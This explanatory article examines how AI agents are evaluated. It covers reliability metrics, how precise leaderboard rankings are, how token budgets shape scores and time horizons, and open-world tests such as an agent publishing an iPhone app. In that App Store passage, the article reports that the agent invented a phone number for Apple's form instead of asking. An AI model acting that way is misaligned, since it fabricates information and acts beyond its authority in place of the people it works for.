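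By November 2026, the site listed 26,597 trials. The group had stopped adding new models to the main leaderboard to work on reliability, so the leaderboard's top scores are from models released in 2025.

### Accuracy and reliability

*New paper* gives a flight-booking example in which an agent with a 2% chance of error per call has about a 36% chance of completing 50 calls, if errors are independent. Errors are not independent when an agent can notice and repair them, because later calls then depend on what went wrong earlier. In the leaderboard's logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed when they had fixed a failed tool call or a missed instruction during the run. Easier tasks or better models may explain part of this difference. But if an agent repaired 80% of its errors, its effective error rate would fall from 2% to 0.4% per call, and its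 chance of completing 50 calls would rise to about 82%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability directly. They drew on engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency: whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
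- Robustness: whether it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, and whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results.

To measure how consistent results were, for example, they ran each task five times and calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the metric is designed to ignore accuracy.

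The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from TAU-bench. They left out the other 24 because those had errors, such as wrong answers in the scoring key.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating their overall chance of success. On GAIA, however, they had not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. Many models were still sensitive to rewording, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can find more ways to solve a task,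 so their runs vary more.

Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, lists uneven reliability scores on two benchmarks. On one, the model scored 0.95 for robustness and 0.61 for consistency, with 62.8% accuracy. On the other, it scored 0.97 for robustness and 0.84 for consistency, with 79.5% accuracy.

The small overall gain partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues built the reliability score, an equal average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so that part of the average had little room to rise. The group acknowledges that such scoring choices are subjective. It also used just two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and another scaffold might give different results. The low consistency scores are more direct evidence of a problem, since they don't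 depend on the weighting.

How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output. The same agent could be unacceptable for issuing refunds without review.

### How precise agent rankings are

Standard software makes scores easier to compare, but a ranking can still change with the choice of tasks or scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's ranking would hold up under new conditions. The estimates ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. The leaderboard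 therefore ranks systems much more reliably than it ranks models.

More tasks would not help much. As the number of tasks grows, the figure for models approaches a ceiling of

V / (V + W/n),

where V is the variance from lasting differences between models, W is the variance from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and n is the number of scaffolds. If W is twice V, two scaffolds give a ceiling of 0.5 and six give 0.75, however many tasks there are. On the leaderboard's benchmarks, unlimited extra tasks would add at most about 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, the figure would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. This fits what the leaderboard team had seen on that benchmark, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with the other.

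Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raises the projected figure more, from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests costs more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues calculate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a figure of 0.71 for $8,144. These projections are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

The high figures for complete systems come from a mix of strong and weak ones, and the best systems are harder to tell apart. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line terminal. They found no significant difference between any of the 45 pairs on either leaderboard. Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. When they applied stricter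 tests to SWE-bench Verified, the median agent lost 17.7% of the fixes that had originally passed, and 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking swapped places.

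## What the argument means for capability forecasts

### Extending a line of scores

A common way to forecast AI capability is to plot the scores of successive systems against their release dates, fit a line and extend it. Accuracy is awkward for this because it can't rise above 100%. Many forecasters therefore use an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Researchers measure the length of each task by timing skilled people on it. They then run the agent on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If that length doubles every six months, a two-hour horizon becomes eight hours after a year and 32 hours after two.

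"AI Agents That Matter" makes no forecasts, but its argument applies to forecasts based on benchmark scores. Scores can rise because models have improved, or because developers spend more on each task or fit their agents to the test. In the HumanEval experiment, the warming strategy scored 3.6 points higher than a single call to the same model, GPT-4. On a chart of accuracy over time, that increase would look the same as one from a better model.

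Some sources of these gains will run out sooner than others. Spending can rise only while someone is willing to pay, although falling prices can postpone that limit. AlphaCode also gained less from each further tenfold increase in samples. Hardcoded procedures like STeP's add nothing on tasks outside the benchmark. A forecaster who extends the trend line without separating these causes assumes that their combined effect will continue at the same pace.

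Kapoor and colleagues also point out that agent benchmarks can understate capability, because most allow no human help. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-4's unaided score on the hard programming problems in Shi and colleagues' study would have concluded that it couldn't solve them, but it solved most of them with simple feedback from a person. Kapoor and colleagues note that most real use falls between the two situations that tests cover, a chatbot answering questions and an agent working without supervision. They also warn that a score with human help depends partly on the helper's skill.

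### What a token limit hides

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have a different worry, that low token limits can make an agent's score understate what it can do. Evaluators usually stop an agent once it has processed a set number of tokens, called its token budget. If the budget is low, the agent may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by allowing between 5 million and 30 million tokens per run. They tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple scaffold. When a run's working text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier steps with a summary so the agent could continue. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the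 run ended if it kept repeating itself. In half the runs the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the rest it learned only that the software had saved the answer.

The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the largest budget the team tested. The gains are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
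|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains have margins of error almost as wide as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure is based on 12 problems. The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes this and related work, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports an improvement of about 25% on those benchmarks at 10 million. More tokens hardly helped on HealthBench. AISI's explanation is that extra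 tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

McFadyen and colleagues scored generously, counting a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even in runs where the agent couldn't know which one it was. The same kind of oracle raised Codex's score when it had a hundred tries. When the team counted only the first or last answer in those runs, solve rates fell on most of the benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The team used deliberately simple methods, though, and a scaffold designed for one benchmark might get more out of the same budget.

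With large budgets, newer models could solve more of the tasks on all five benchmarks and on a set of AISI's cybersecurity tasks, and they solved them more consistently on all of these except HealthBench. Testing every model with the same budget limit can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's.

The kind of spending that helps has also changed since 2024. "AI Agents That Matter" calls retrying a "scientifically meaningless" way to raise accuracy, because it doesn't show whether a design is better. McFadyen and colleagues tested something similar by splitting one run's budget among ten separate runs and counting a success in any of them. This raised the average on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. The benefit tended to be smaller for newer models, and for three of the newest, one long run on FrontierMath beat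 ten short ones. Spending and model quality are therefore hard to separate, because part of the improvement in models is that they make better use of long runs.

### Time horizons at different budgets

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

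The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI uses an 80% success rate for its cybersecurity tasks, which is stricter than METR's 50%. At that threshold, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

The token budget also changes how fast the measured horizon grows. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons on these tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, using the lower limit. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows about sixfold in a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year.

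Every model on a given line gets the same number of tokens, so rising token use can't explain the growth. These lines are therefore better evidence that models are improving than a leaderboard on which each developer decides how much to spend. But training on similar tasks could also contribute to the growth, and the lines cover only narrow cybersecurity problems.

A forecaster also needs to know whether longer tasks cost more per hour of human work. AISI's larger token budget was 20 times the smaller one and gave a horizon seven times as long, so the budget per hour of horizon rose from about 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. The average run may use much less than the budget. AISI also fitted a curve to the cheapest successful run on each task and reports that tokens grow as human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, which would mean that tokens per hour stay level or fall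 as tasks get longer. But AISI's rough examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which suggest that tokens per hour rise. The evidence doesn't settle whether longer horizons will be affordable as soon as they are possible.

### Reading a curve of performance against spending

AISI and the Princeton group both recommend reporting performance across a range of spending, but they want to learn different things from it. A company choosing an agent wants to know when further spending stops being worthwhile, while someone assessing the risk of a cyberattack wants to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve, even at a price no ordinary customer would pay.

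Cost still matters for risk. McFadyen and colleagues note that the low-cost end of the curve shows what attackers with little money could do. An attack that only a government can afford today may come within a small criminal group's budget as prices fall, so the curve helps predict when a danger will spread.

The choice between tokens and dollars can also change the result. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and token use for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost for only one, because its tokens were expensive.

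A 2026 note by METR describes several ways to turn these curves into a single number. Suppose an agent scores 70 on a task after spending $100 and levels off at 75 before it reaches $1,000. A human expert needs $1,000 to score 70 and $3,000 to score 90. The same curves then give several answers:

- Score at a fixed budget: the agent gets 70 for $100. This is how most tests work, and it is adequate if more spending would barely change the score.
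- Score at the plateau: the agent gets 75, however much anyone spends. Some curves never level off, and then this number doesn't exist.
- Relative cost at a fixed score: a score of 70 costs ten times as much from the expert.
- Expenditure horizon: this is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money. Here it lies between $1,000, where the agent leads by 75 to 70, and $3,000, where it trails by 75 to 90.

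The relative cost is most useful to a buyer, and the plateau is most useful to someone asking what is possible at any price. METR cites the passage in "AI Agents That Matter" about unbounded cost as a criticism of scores at one fixed budget, so the paper's argument supports AISI's complaint as well as the case for keeping costs down. METR also warns that gains of the same size can differ greatly in value. Going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% nobody has to check the work.

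### Open-world evaluations

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, were giving more weight to how tests understate agents. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026), which they wrote with a group that included two contributors to the AISI paper, argues that benchmarks can either overstate or understate what agents can do. Any task precise enough for a benchmark is precise enough for developers to train on, and modern training increasingly uses tasks that resemble benchmarks. A good score may therefore not carry over to messier work, even if the exact test questions are new. But a capable agent can also score poorly because of a CAPTCHA, a limit on requests or a tight budget.

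One proposal is to add a few long tasks in real settings. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers read the logs instead of relying on one score. This can show what an agent can do at its best, but a single success is little evidence of how often it would succeed.

In their first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. In about 45 minutes it wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash, and once because the agent couldn't find login details the team had already given it.

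The logs showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the finished app had a sound switch that did nothing. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app, so the total overstates the cost of making an app by a factor of about 40. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check and, without any prompting, cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

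In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues reported a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data in tables has changed. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. One received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

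The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents failed on research judgment instead, dropping promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When their own AI reviewers rejected the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

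A higher spending limit probably wouldn't have helped, because both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. This is a counterexample to the idea that low budgets explain most failures. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold went wrong in much the same ways. Still, Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions.

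Agents have done better on research tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at optimizing language models at the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

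These results are compatible with the two rejections, because an agent can be good at improving a known measure and still choose a poor research question. A forecast of automated AI research therefore depends on how much of that research consists of improving known measures, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

### "Too early to tell"

In July 2024, the Princeton group wrote in *New paper* that it was "too early to tell" whether agents were all hype. Besides the failed gadgets, they pointed to Devin, a much-publicised "AI software engineer" that was still available only through a waiting list four months after its announcement. They thought models could already do many of the jobs people wanted from an assistant, but not reliably enough to make successful products.

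Agents now do substantial work. Nicholas Carlini used a group of Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as strong evidence that agents can work productively on well-specified tasks for a long time, but weaker evidence that the result meets professional standards. AI has also produced original research in areas where answers can be checked. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

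The 2024 concern about agents' reliability has held up better than the doubt about their capability. Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall gains in reliability over two years in which accuracy rose steadily. A forecast of what agents can do at their best may therefore greatly overstate how much work people can safely leave to them.
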